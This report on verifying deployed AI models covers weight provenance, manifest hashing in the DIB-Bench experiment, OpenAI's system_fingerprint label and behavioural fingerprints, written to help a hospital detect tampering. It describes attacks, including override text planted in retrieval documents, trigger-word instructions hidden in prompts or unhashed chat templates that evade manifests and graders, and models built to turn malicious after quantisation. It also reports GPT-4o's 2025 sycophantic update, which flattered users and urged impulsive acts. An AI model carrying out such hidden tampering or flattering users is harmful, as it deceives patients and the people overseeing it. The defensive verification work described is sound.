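The kit takes five measurements from the weights. The first is how the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers it stores for each word or part of a word) are positioned relative to one another, and the second is how their lengths vary. The third comes from the small layers that keep the numbers inside the model within a steady range. The fourth tracks how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer, and the fifth directly compares samples of weights in corresponding layers. The kit combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

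This works because adapting a model usually changes its weights only a little, while two models trained separately have essentially uncorrelated weights, even when they share the same design. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two lists of numbers are, is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.996 for the four weights above, before and after quantisation.

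Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score above 0.70 as a match. The kit got four pairs wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary, so they appear to be related pairs that the kit failed to match. It matched every ordinary quantised or retrained copy.

These results are encouraging but probably overstate accuracy. Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one that produced these results, to decide how much each measurement should count. Also, 56 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false accept rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, if the comparisons were independent, a search through 150 entries would have a 78% chance of producing at least one accidental match.

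A shortcut in Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is more worrying. The kit first reads the configuration file that describes a model's architecture. According to the documentation, if the architecture closely matches that of a known model, the kit gives the verdict "Confirmed Match" regardless of how the weights compare. Yet Cisco notes in its announcement that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The kit's strongest verdict can therefore rest on a text file that anyone who uploads a model can edit, so a careful user would look at the weight score separately.

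In *Models don't have passports*, a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the 15 nearest neighbours of each of 22 Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. On average, 20.9% of the neighbours were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole database. For Nemotron models built on Llama, the figure was zero. The fingerprints therefore reflect ancestry across a group of models, but Chang and colleagues don't treat this pattern as proof of where any single model came from.

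The database had grown to 184 models by August 2026, less than 0.01% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face. That understates its reach, because one base model can have thousands of descendants, though these are hard to count. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models on the site named a base model. A scan could identify some of the missing base models, but Cisco warns on the database's Hugging Face page that new or rare designs may match nothing.

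*Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that most such scores also don't show which of two models was derived from the other, because comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. It proposes adding a third model from the same family and comparing the directions in which the weights have moved.

The bigger limitation for the hospital is that a match would show only that its file belongs to the right family. Cisco defines two models as related if the weights of one derive from those of the other, which includes quantised, retrained and merged copies. A copy that someone has retrained to ignore dosage warnings therefore still counts as related to the original.

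### How much difference to accept

The hospital wants a comparison that accepts harmless conversion and rejects malicious edits. The toy example shows why this is difficult. If an attacker changes the last stored number from 5 to 4, the weights become 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. The cosine similarity to the original is then 0.998, higher than the 0.996 for the copy that was only converted.

A more sensitive method is to redo the conversion and compare the result with the downloaded file, weight by weight. When Liu and Tsai quantised a model with 1.5 billion weights under two rounding settings, only 0.22% of the weights differed, most of them very slightly. Changing a stored number by one step typically changed a weight by about 20 times as much, so they counted the weights that had changed by more than a set amount.

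The hospital then has to decide how many such weights to tolerate. In the honest conversions that Liu and Tsai compared, they made up at most 0.19% of all weights. With the limit set there, the test raised no false alarms and caught every model in which Liu and Tsai had altered at least 0.2% of the weights at random, but about 2 million random edits could still go undetected. If the hospital knew which two software setups it was comparing, it could set a much stricter limit, and that number would fall to about 200,000. Each additional setup it has to allow for lets an attacker make more edits without being detected.

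Even the stricter limit doesn't guarantee safety, because the harm an edit does depends on its location as well as its size. Liu and Tsai changed the numbers tied to a single word, keeping each change too small for the test to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same approach failed on another of their three prompts, so an attacker can't change every answer this way. But a model that writes discharge summaries uses many single words that matter, such as drug names.

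Removing the harmless differences is better than tolerating them. Liu and Tsai found that turning off the combined multiply-and-add step with a compiler setting made two different types of computer produce identical files for all four kinds of quantisation they tested. The effect on quality was too small to measure reliably. If everyone used the setting, any edit to the converted file would change the hash. But as of September 2026, the developers of llama.cpp, which most of these conversions rely on, hadn't made it the default, and an older version of the program still produced small differences between computers in some files.

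With that setting in place, whoever converts a model could sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, so the hospital would only need to look them up. These parties would have to reconvert the whole file, because checking a sample of blocks could miss a small change. If an attacker has altered one block in a million, checking 10,000 blocks at random gives a 1% chance of finding an altered one.

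Without waiting for any of this, the hospital can download the signed original, verify it and do the conversion itself. Or the auditor can examine the quantised file and enrol its hash directly, but no auditor will want to do this for every version of a model, and one publisher offered 23 quantised versions of a single small model.

Enrolling the quantised file has another advantage. Researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and turns malicious only after quantisation. The developer's signature on such a model would be valid, and an honest conversion would reproduce the malicious copy exactly. An auditor who tested only the original would miss the problem, so the hospital needs the audit to cover the version it will run.

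## Hashing the whole deployment: the DIB-Bench experiment

Verifying a model's weights doesn't check the system prompt, the tools or the other software around the model. The obvious remedy is to hash every part of the system. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang et al., 2026) compares this approach with the more common practice of sending a system test questions and grading the answers. The test is called DIB-Bench, after "deployment-integrity blindness", the paper's term for when a system's answers pass even though the system isn't the one on record.

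### Six parts and six kinds of tampering

The systems in DIB-Bench are agents, which are language models that can act through tools. Su and colleagues divide an agent into six parts:

- the model and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads
- the system prompt
- the tools, including their descriptions and the software that routes requests to them
- retrieval, meaning the documents the agent can look up and the rules for fetching them
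- software dependencies, the versions of the other programs it needs
- post-processing, which covers anything that software does to an answer after the model has written it

A declared manifest lists the hash each part should have. A second manifest lists the hashes of the parts in use, and the comparison passes only if all six match.

The team tampered with one part of the system at a time, which made seven conditions including the untouched system. They used the same 120 invented tasks in each condition. The agent had to answer questions from given facts, apply a policy, choose a tool, keep a secret, and respond to planted checks called canaries. The team tested three pairs of models (a declared model and its substitute), each pair with three random seeds, which makes nine runs and 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 graded answers.

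Three main graders scored the answers. The simplest applied fixed rules, such as looking for an expected phrase. The other two were language models. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and GPT-5-nano, the strongest of the three graders, is a small commercial model from OpenAI.

| What the team changed | Passed fixed rules | Passed Qwen3-8B | Passed GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
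| Replaced the model | 95.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Added an unauthorised instruction to the prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Made a restricted tool look safe | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Planted override text in the retrieval rules or documents | 89.0% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Changed the software dependencies | 97.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Altered answers after the model wrote them | 61.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
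| Average of the six kinds of tampering | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

The manifest comparison flagged every tampered system and passed every untouched one. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, because each kind of tampering changed a part that the manifest listed. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and tested unlisted parts separately.

### Why a better grader passed more tampered systems

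A grader judges whether an answer is good, and most of the tampering left most answers good. Changing the dependencies, for instance, had almost no effect on the pass rate, so a grader that passed those answers was correct. A grader that is better at recognising correct answers will therefore pass more answers from a tampered system.

Fixed rules fail some tampered systems almost by accident. They reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so if tampering changes an answer's wording, a rule may fail it even though the content is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites one in which a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers to a set of maths problems but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rules recognised only 78% of the correct answers on a harder set.

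GPT-5-nano may also have passed more answers than the fixed rules did because it accepted wrong ones. Language models used as graders often do this, and one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers in the same maths comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite. The pass rate in DIB-Bench rose most where the team had altered the finished answers, from 61.9% under fixed rules to 77.4% under GPT-5-nano. The pass rates alone don't show how many of the extra passes went to correct answers.

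The rise from 88.6% to 94.1% makes GPT-5-nano, the better grader, look worse than it was, because it also passed more answers from the untouched system. Detection depends on the gap between the untouched and tampered systems, which was 9.0 percentage points under fixed rules, 10.6 under Qwen3-8B and 5.6 under GPT-5-nano. Qwen3-8B therefore separated them slightly better than the rules did. None of the three came close to a usable test for tampering, but GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning effort, so these results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

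Explicitly telling GPT-5-nano to flag answers that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy didn't help. In Su and colleagues' test, it flagged 54.0% of the answers from the untouched system and 52.6% of those from the system with a tampered prompt.

Stricter rules didn't help much either. They cut the average pass rate for tampered systems to 73.1%, but also cut the untouched system's rate to 85.4%. A hospital that required 90% of answers to pass under the strict rules would reject all six tampered systems and the untouched one.

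Grading worked when the questions happened to test what had changed. Under the standard rules, the system with altered answers passed none of the secret-keeping tasks, and the one with a tampered tool passed only 64% of the tool-choice tasks. Both did much better on most of the other tasks. Replacing a model with one less than a quarter of its size was also partly visible in the pass rates, which were 85.6% under the standard rules and 38.3% under the strict ones. But when the team replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the pass rate rose from 92.8% to 100%, so a hospital checking only the score would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

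The team also tried a behavioural fingerprint in the style of LLMmap, which identified the correct model among three candidates 76.7% of the time. It could not detect the other five kinds of tampering, because they don't change the model. A method like FLIPS, which can also distinguish configurations of a single model, might detect some of them.

### What no set of answers can reveal

Su and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method of this kind, however good the grader. For any question, the registered system, A, and the tampered system, B, each have some probability of giving each possible answer. The total variation distance between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers. It is 0 if they behave identically on that question and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The output shift, ε, is the average of this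 distance over the test questions.

Now take any test that draws N questions independently, looks at the answers and decides whether to flag the system. Then:

|Pr(flags B) − Pr(flags A)| ≤ Nε

The left side is the test's advantage, meaning how much more often it flags the tampered system than the honest one. One question can add at most ε to this advantage, and N independent questions can add at most Nε. Fixed rules, language models and behavioural fingerprints all work from the same answers, so the limit applies to all three.

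Suppose a tampered prompt makes the hospital's service give wrong doses for patients who take methotrexate and changes nothing else. One test note in 1,000 mentions the drug, so ε is at most 0.001. With 100 test notes, the advantage is at most 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags the honest system 5% of the time will flag the tampered one at most 15% of the time. The 0.1 limit is close to the 9.5% chance that 100 random notes include a methotrexate patient. With 3,000 notes, that chance rises to 95%. But if no note in the verifier's pool mentions methotrexate, ε is zero and the test can't detect the tampering, however many notes it uses.

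The theorem also shows that if ε is above zero, a test can tell the systems apart with an error rate below δ, given about (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) samples. For an ε of 0.001 and an error rate of 5%, that comes to 7.4 million. This figure allows for the worst case, in which B gives the same answers as A with very slightly different frequencies. For a verifier who knows the correct dose for each note, the 3,000 samples are enough.

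The shift depends on the questions as well as on the two systems. If the verifier sends only notes about methotrexate, one note may be enough, but the verifier would have to guess which drug to ask about.

To test whether such a change could be built, the team added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a certain word appeared. The tampered Qwen2.5 7B made the same decisions as the untouched one on all 120 ordinary tasks, but 81.0% of its answers were harmful on 58 tasks that contained the word. The harmful share was 48.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for the larger Qwen2.5 14B, perhaps because a more capable model follows a hidden instruction more reliably. The manifest comparison detected the tampering in all three models because the prompt's hash had changed.

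The matching decisions do not quite prove that ε was zero, although Su and colleagues treat them as proof. A system that decided differently on 2.5% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of matching on all 120, and two answers can reach the same decision in different words. For at least one of the three models, some decisions did differ, though never more than 3.4% of them. A verifier with a trusted copy of the system might notice such differences by comparing answers one by one, but a grader that only counts acceptable answers would not.

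### Parts the manifest leaves out

Likewise, the manifest can reveal changes only in the parts it lists. The DIB-Bench manifest didn't list the temperature, so when the team raised it from 0 to 0.7, every hash still matched even though a third of the answers changed. The manifest also omitted the chat template, which combines the system prompt and the user's message into the single text the model reads. Inserting an instruction into the template changed 77.5% of the answers, and again every hash matched.

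The team then put a harmful instruction with a trigger word in a part of the system that the manifest didn't list. The manifest still matched, and on ordinary tasks the system behaved like the untouched one. On tasks with the trigger, 86.2% of its answers were harmful. A harmful change in an unlisted part can therefore pass both the manifest check and a behavior check that uses ordinary tasks.

Su and colleagues recommend adding the chat template to the manifest, or hashing the complete prompt after the software has assembled it. Either change closes the gap they found, but the hashes will still miss changes to any part that nobody thought to list. They also recommend that every evaluation report state which parts are hashed.

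*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a signed manifest for an agent's tools that also covers configuration files, the switches that turn features on and off, and any outside services a tool depends on. It suggests recording which settings the software reads as it runs, so auditors can look for ones missing from the manifest.

Ordinary product updates can change many parts of a deployed AI system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. In April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt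 to keep answers short.

A manifest with the six DIB-Bench parts would have flagged the new prompt line. It would probably have flagged the bug too, if one of the hashes covered the assistant's own code. The effort level is easier to miss, because the assistant sends it with each request, like a temperature setting. Grading also missed the problems at first. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce them, and the prompt line had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. Only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop.

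Tools are harder to check because they often run on someone else's computer. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An operator can hash a tool's description, but the company that runs the tool can change its behavior without changing the description. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onward, seven tools returned different results than they had at the start, although every server still reported its original version number.

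*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the public registry of these MCP servers doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect changes to them from its data. Among servers with more than one registered version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. For tools like these, the verifier has to combine hashes with test requests, and the theorem's limit on test questions applies again.

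Official guidance covers less than the DIB-Bench manifest. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components. The list includes hashes of models and datasets, but not of the system prompt, the chat template or the sampling settings. A company could fill in every field and still be unable to detect most of the tampering in DIB-Bench from its inventory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller inventory for agents that includes prompts and the servers that supply tools.

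### When harmless changes break the match

Every item added to a manifest is another thing that can change for an innocent reason. When Su and colleagues reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, the comparison failed every time, although every decision stayed the same. A minor update to one of the dependencies had the same result.

People who run large computer systems have dealt with false alarms like these for years. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes monitoring software that compares the hash of every loaded file with an approved list, and so reports legitimate updates as violations. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments on a modern tool of this kind, in which unexpected operating system updates still caused false alarms and the experimenters found five weaknesses that let real attacks through.

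AI systems may change more often than operating systems do. In May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's promise to publish its prompts from then on. A hash of the prompt would have exposed the change at once. But *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows that xAI itself revised a Grok prompt repeatedly within one week, and each revision would have set off the same alarm. Someone would have had to read every new prompt to tell which changes mattered.

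Leaving the parts that change most out of the hash can reduce the number of alarms. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) does this for robots. Its identity hash covers the names of a robot's abilities, such as "grasp", but not their versions, so an operator can upgrade "grasp" from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 without invalidating the robot's certificate. This suits an operator who tests each upgrade separately. It would be a poor choice for the hospital, because a bad upgrade wouldn't change the hash either.

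A better option is to keep the strict hashes and make each alarm quick to investigate. In DIB-Bench, every mismatch identified exactly which part had changed. If only the prompt's hash differs, a reviewer can compare the old and new prompts in a few minutes. Signatures can also help. In the 2021 operating system paper, a software publisher signs the files in an update so that monitors can recognise them as legitimate. An AI developer could sign new prompts in the same way, as some already sign weights. The hospital would then know that the developer had approved the new wording, but not whether an auditor had tested it.

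### Who reports the hashes

In DIB-Bench, the experimenters produced both manifests and had no reason to lie about either. A hospital that runs its own agent can also hash the parts itself, but one that rents a service would have to rely on the provider for the second manifest. Without attestation, a dishonest provider could copy the registered hashes. Su and colleagues say they didn't test anyone able to forge a manifest, so their perfect detection rate depends on the manifests being honest.

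Honest reports would still be useful. Anthropic did not want to hide its three changes, and users could have seen from a published manifest on which days something had changed. For many commercial models, though, the hospital can't get the hash of the weights, which is the most important one, because developers of closed models don't give it to their customers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells anyone who writes an inventory without access to the model file to enter the hash as "unknown".

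## OpenAI's system_fingerprint label: when the provider supplies the identifier

A provider that keeps the hash of its weights secret can still attach a label to each answer, identifying the system that produced it. The auditor would record the label during the examination, and the hospital would check that its own answers carry the same one. In November 2023, OpenAI began attaching such a label, called system_fingerprint, which is a short code such as fp_772e8125bb. OpenAI assigns the code and hasn't published exactly how. Outsiders can't recompute it the way they could a hash, and it doesn't summarise the model's behaviour.

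### What OpenAI told developers to do with it

OpenAI introduced the label along with a setting called the seed, which fixes a model's random choices of words so that the same request should get the same answer. This works only while nothing changes on OpenAI's computers, and the label was supposed to reveal such changes. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the label as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. OpenAI advises developers to keep the seed and every other setting fixed and compare the labels. If the labels match, the answers should be mostly identical, and if they don't, a change at OpenAI may explain any difference. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gives customers much the same advice in *Reproducible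 output*.

A matching label did not guarantee identical answers. In an OpenAI demonstration, five requests for a short news item about Mars, with the same seed and a temperature of 0, all returned the same label, but only two of the answers were identical.

OpenAI expected to make updates that change the label "a few times a year". It also warned that the label changes whenever a developer changes a request's settings. A developer who kept the settings fixed might therefore have expected the same label for months at a time. But a user of OpenAI's forum reported in *AI model fingerprints are not unique* that four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo had returned two different labels. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) still recommends that researchers record the label, among other measures, but notes that it changes frequently.

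OpenAI is now phasing the label out. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older interface, marks both the seed and system_fingerprint as deprecated. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects. That API's answers include the model's name but no system_fingerprint, as the field list in OpenAI's *Get a model response* shows.

### 69,600 responses from six names

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label could identify a system over time. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests, collecting 11,600 responses for each name, or about 190 a day. They used the same seed, account and internet address throughout and set the temperature to 0, so any new label had to come from a change on OpenAI's side.

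Two of the names, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o, are general, and OpenAI can point them to newer versions. The other four end in a date, and OpenAI describes dated versions as fixed.

| Model name | Distinct labels | Share of responses with the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
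| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Given these numbers, the label can't serve as the key to a registry entry. Suppose an auditor had enrolled the dated version of GPT-4.1 under its most common label. A verifier who picked one of the 11,600 responses at random would have found that label 8.4% of the time, so more than nine in ten lookups would have ended in a false reject even if the model never changed. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had the fewest labels, about eight in ten would have.

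The auditor could instead enrol every label that appears during the examination, but even thousands of requests may not reveal them all. The general name gpt-4.1 seems to have pointed to the April 2025 version during the test. The two names shared 156 labels, and another 67 appeared only under the general name. If both names used the same pool of servers, then 11,600 requests to the dated version missed at least 67 labels that were in use, and a registry built from those requests would not have contained them. Ristea and Mavroudis don't report how many responses carried those 67 labels, so it's hard to say how often this would have caused a false reject.

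The labels did carry some information. Of the 137 labels that appeared under gpt-4o, 121 also appeared under the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no labels with any other name. A customer who logged the labels could probably have noticed if OpenAI had redirected gpt-4o to the November version.

### A new label doesn't mean a new model

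A change in weights, hardware, software or settings can produce a new label, so none of this shows that OpenAI changed the weights of any dated version. A single set of weights running on ten kinds of server, with five releases of the serving software and four settings, would give 200 combinations. OpenAI may well have served the dated GPT-4.1 from the same weights under all 163 labels.

There is some evidence that OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely next words or word fragments. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, but none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Those included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they tracked from June to December 2025. A few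 months later, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 system_fingerprint labels for that same version.

The two periods don't overlap. Chauvin and colleagues also counted only large shifts, so they could have missed small changes, and their method can't tell new weights from new infrastructure. Still, if most new labels had meant a noticeably different model, and OpenAI was issuing labels at anything like the same rate in 2025, they should have detected a change. So most of the labels probably reflect differences between servers.

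### Findings that no longer belong to a system

A registry key needs a property that Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. An identifier *i*, such as a model name, leads to a configuration of a system, or to nothing if OpenAI has retired the name. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that someone reaches through *i* on occasion *c*. The identifier is stable over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every *c* in C. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these, so a name can be stable for a day but not for a year.

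Git, the program most software developers use to track versions, has identifiers that differ in how reliably they refer to one version. A branch name moves to the newest version by design. A tag is supposed to stay on one version, but its owner can move it. A commit hash can't move, because Git computes it from the content. A dated model name is most like a tag. It refers to the same model as long as OpenAI keeps its promise not to change the model, and customers have no way to check.

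Under the strict definition, an identifier fails only if it leads to configurations that are "materially different". Ristea and Mavroudis conclude from their test that none of the six names was stable enough, but they didn't check whether systems with different labels behaved differently. Their data show that the label is unusable, but not whether the dated names are also unstable.

An auditor's finding is "bound" if its identifier stays stable wherever and whenever people will rely on the finding, and "unbound" otherwise, even if the finding was accurate. Suppose the auditor reports that the hospital's model invents a medication in one note out of 500, and a second team later measures one in 50. If the identifier is stable, either one team made a mistake or the two measured different things. If it isn't, the system may have changed in between, and nobody can repeat the first test to find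 out. Better testing can correct a false finding, but it can't fix an unbound one, because no one knows which system to test.

Regulators run into the same problem. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which was supposed to fix this.

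### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable shows how quickly a finding about a deployed model can become outdated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the new version in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

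Within six days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. While OpenAI was switching between them, two people could have been using different versions at the same time.

A researcher testing ChatGPT on April 23 might have found that it rarely encouraged people to stop taking prescribed medicine. A colleague who repeated the test on April 26 might have got a much worse result. Both would have been right, because they tested different systems. By May the first finding presumably applied again, but outsiders could no longer check the second because OpenAI had withdrawn that version.

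OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, not because it was trying to pass off one model as another. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. The system_fingerprint label wouldn't have warned ChatGPT's users either, since OpenAI returned it only to developers who connected their own software to its models.

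Afterwards OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. For example, its *Model release notes* say that on January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, but the model's name stayed the same. Announcements like this give the hospital a date and a reason to ask questions, though the change might be too small to require a new assessment under EU law. They don't help much when a provider serves different versions to different people, whether to test an update on a few users, comply with local rules or apply special filters to some accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis list all of these as ordinary practice. Their test used a single account, so it would have missed any such differences between customers.

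### What a usable label would need

A provider could offer a much better label than system_fingerprint without revealing its weights. It would first have to publish what the label covers and what makes it change. The customer's settings shouldn't affect it. If the hospital raises the maximum answer length, the label should stay the same, because the provider hasn't changed anything.

The label also needs at least three fields: one for the weights, one for the system prompt and filters, and one for the serving software and hardware. When the provider adds a new type of server, only the last field changes, and the hospital can usually keep using the system. When the weights field changes, the audit does not apply until someone has investigated the change. A provider that stores the same model in several formats for different chips would have several values for the weights field, and the auditor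 would have to enrol each one.

Separate fields would show what had changed, which providers currently won't disclose. When Chauvin and colleagues saw signs of a change, they asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Auditors who test a model before its release could also compare the weights field on their test endpoint with the one on the public endpoint.

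Competitors could use such a label to see when a provider updates its models, and providers may object to that. But competitors can already detect updates on any endpoint that returns probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks at 14 cents per endpoint per year.

The hardest requirement is a way to check the label, since a dishonest provider could replace the model and keep sending the old label. Outsiders can catch some of these replacements by monitoring behavioural fingerprints or output probabilities. If a model's answers shift sharply while every field stays the same, the label is either false or incomplete. An auditor with access to the provider's servers could hash the weight files and confirm that the label is correct that day. Tying the label to each answer would take attestation by a chip or a cryptographic proof.

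An easier step is for the provider to record every change of label, with its date, in a transparency log. The labels could still be false, but if a patient were harmed in June, the provider couldn't secretly change its record later to show that it had claimed to be running a different version at the time.

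## A fingerprint database of 165 models on OpenRouter

When a provider offers no label, or one that the hospital doesn't trust, the verifier can rely only on the model's answers. Even one-word answers reveal a lot about which model produced them. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly returns 42, 37 or 57, and Llama 3.3 most often returns 53. Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times.

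In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Tomáš Bruckner used such habits to build a database of fingerprints for 165 language models, all available through OpenRouter. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account and passes each request to a provider that runs the model. The roughly 326,000 responses cost $34, or about 21 cents per model.

The database has no audit findings, but it has most of what a registry needs: an entry for each model, a rule for comparing a new fingerprint with an entry, and measured error rates.

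### Turning one-word answers into a fingerprint

Each probe asks for one word, such as a random number, colour or city, in one of four languages. A question in a particular language is a cell, and the full set has 40 cells. Bruckner asked each question about 30 times at temperature 1. A model's fingerprint is the set of 40 distributions, one per cell, of how often it gave each answer.

*GPT-4.1 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a web page that republishes some of the data, shows two of these distributions for the number question. In one language, GPT-4.1 said 47 in 22 of 30 replies and 57 in the other eight. In Chinese, it said 57 in 17 replies, 47 in nine, 37 in three and 73 in one.

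Neither distribution is close to uniform. A uniform choice among 100 numbers has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The median across all the cells was 1.0 bit, so a typical answer was about as hard to predict as a fair coin toss.

If a provider stored a model's first answer and replayed it whenever the same question was asked again, the model would look more predictable than it is. About 2,000 cells produced only one answer, but Bruckner checked the response times, and none were fast enough to suggest a replay.

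### Measuring the distance between two models

To compare two distributions, P and Q, Bruckner uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which uses the same measure to compare models' survey answers with people's, gives the formula:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) measures how far P is from that average. It is the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) over all answers x, where P(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of answer x under P and M.

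Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of two models and shows you a single answer from it. The JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives you about which model was chosen. It is 0 if the two models answer identically and 1 if they never give the same answer.

Suppose the registry holds GPT-4.1's 22 and 8, and the hospital's service gives the reverse, with 47 eight times and 57 the other 22 times. Then P is (0.733, 0.267), Q is (0.267, 0.733) and M is (0.5, 0.5), so:

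D(P‖M) = 0.733 × log₂(0.733/0.5) + 0.267 × log₂(0.267/0.5) = 0.405 − 0.242 = 0.163

D(Q‖M) is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is 0.163. If the service had returned 47 in 24 replies and 57 in six, the JSD would have been 0.004. If it had always returned 42, the JSD would have been 1.

To see how much two samples from one model differ by chance, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves. The median JSD for a cell was 0.075 between the two halves and 0.489 between different models. Averaging over all the cells gives a single distance between two fingerprints. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

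### Setting the threshold

This score measures distance rather than similarity, so a value below the threshold counts as a match, and raising the threshold causes more wrong models to be accepted as matches.

Bruckner tested thresholds on 165 genuine comparisons, each between two halves of one model's answers, and 27,060 comparisons between different models. The equal error rate, a standard summary of a biometric test, is the value at the threshold where the false accept rate and the false reject rate are the same. It was 7.3% with all 40 cells. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 models failed to match themselves, and nearly 2,000 of the comparisons between different models counted as matches.

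Judging from other distances in the study, this threshold is a little above 0.3. A service at a distance of 0.2 from its registry entry would pass, and one at 0.45 would fail. Some of the distance between two halves of a model's answers is sampling noise, because each half had only about 15 answers per cell. A verifier who collects more answers should find smaller distances and would need to set a new threshold.

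The hospital could choose a lower threshold than the one where the two rates are equal and accept more false alarms.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 endpoints, each advertised as serving a particular model, and 50 of them (5%) serve a different one. With both error rates at 7.3%, the test catches about 46 of the 50 substitutions, but it also flags about 69 of the 950 endpoints that serve the advertised model. Only 46 of the 115 flags, or 40%, are correct.

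Using fewer probes saves money but makes the flags less reliable. The table applies Bruckner's equal error rates to the same 1,000 endpoints, with 15 requests per cell.

| Cells used | Requests | Equal error rate | Honest endpoints flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% | 221 | 15% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% | 125 | 26% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% | 101 | 31% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% | 90 | 33% |
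| 32 | 480 | 8.4% | 80 | 36% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% | 69 | 40% |

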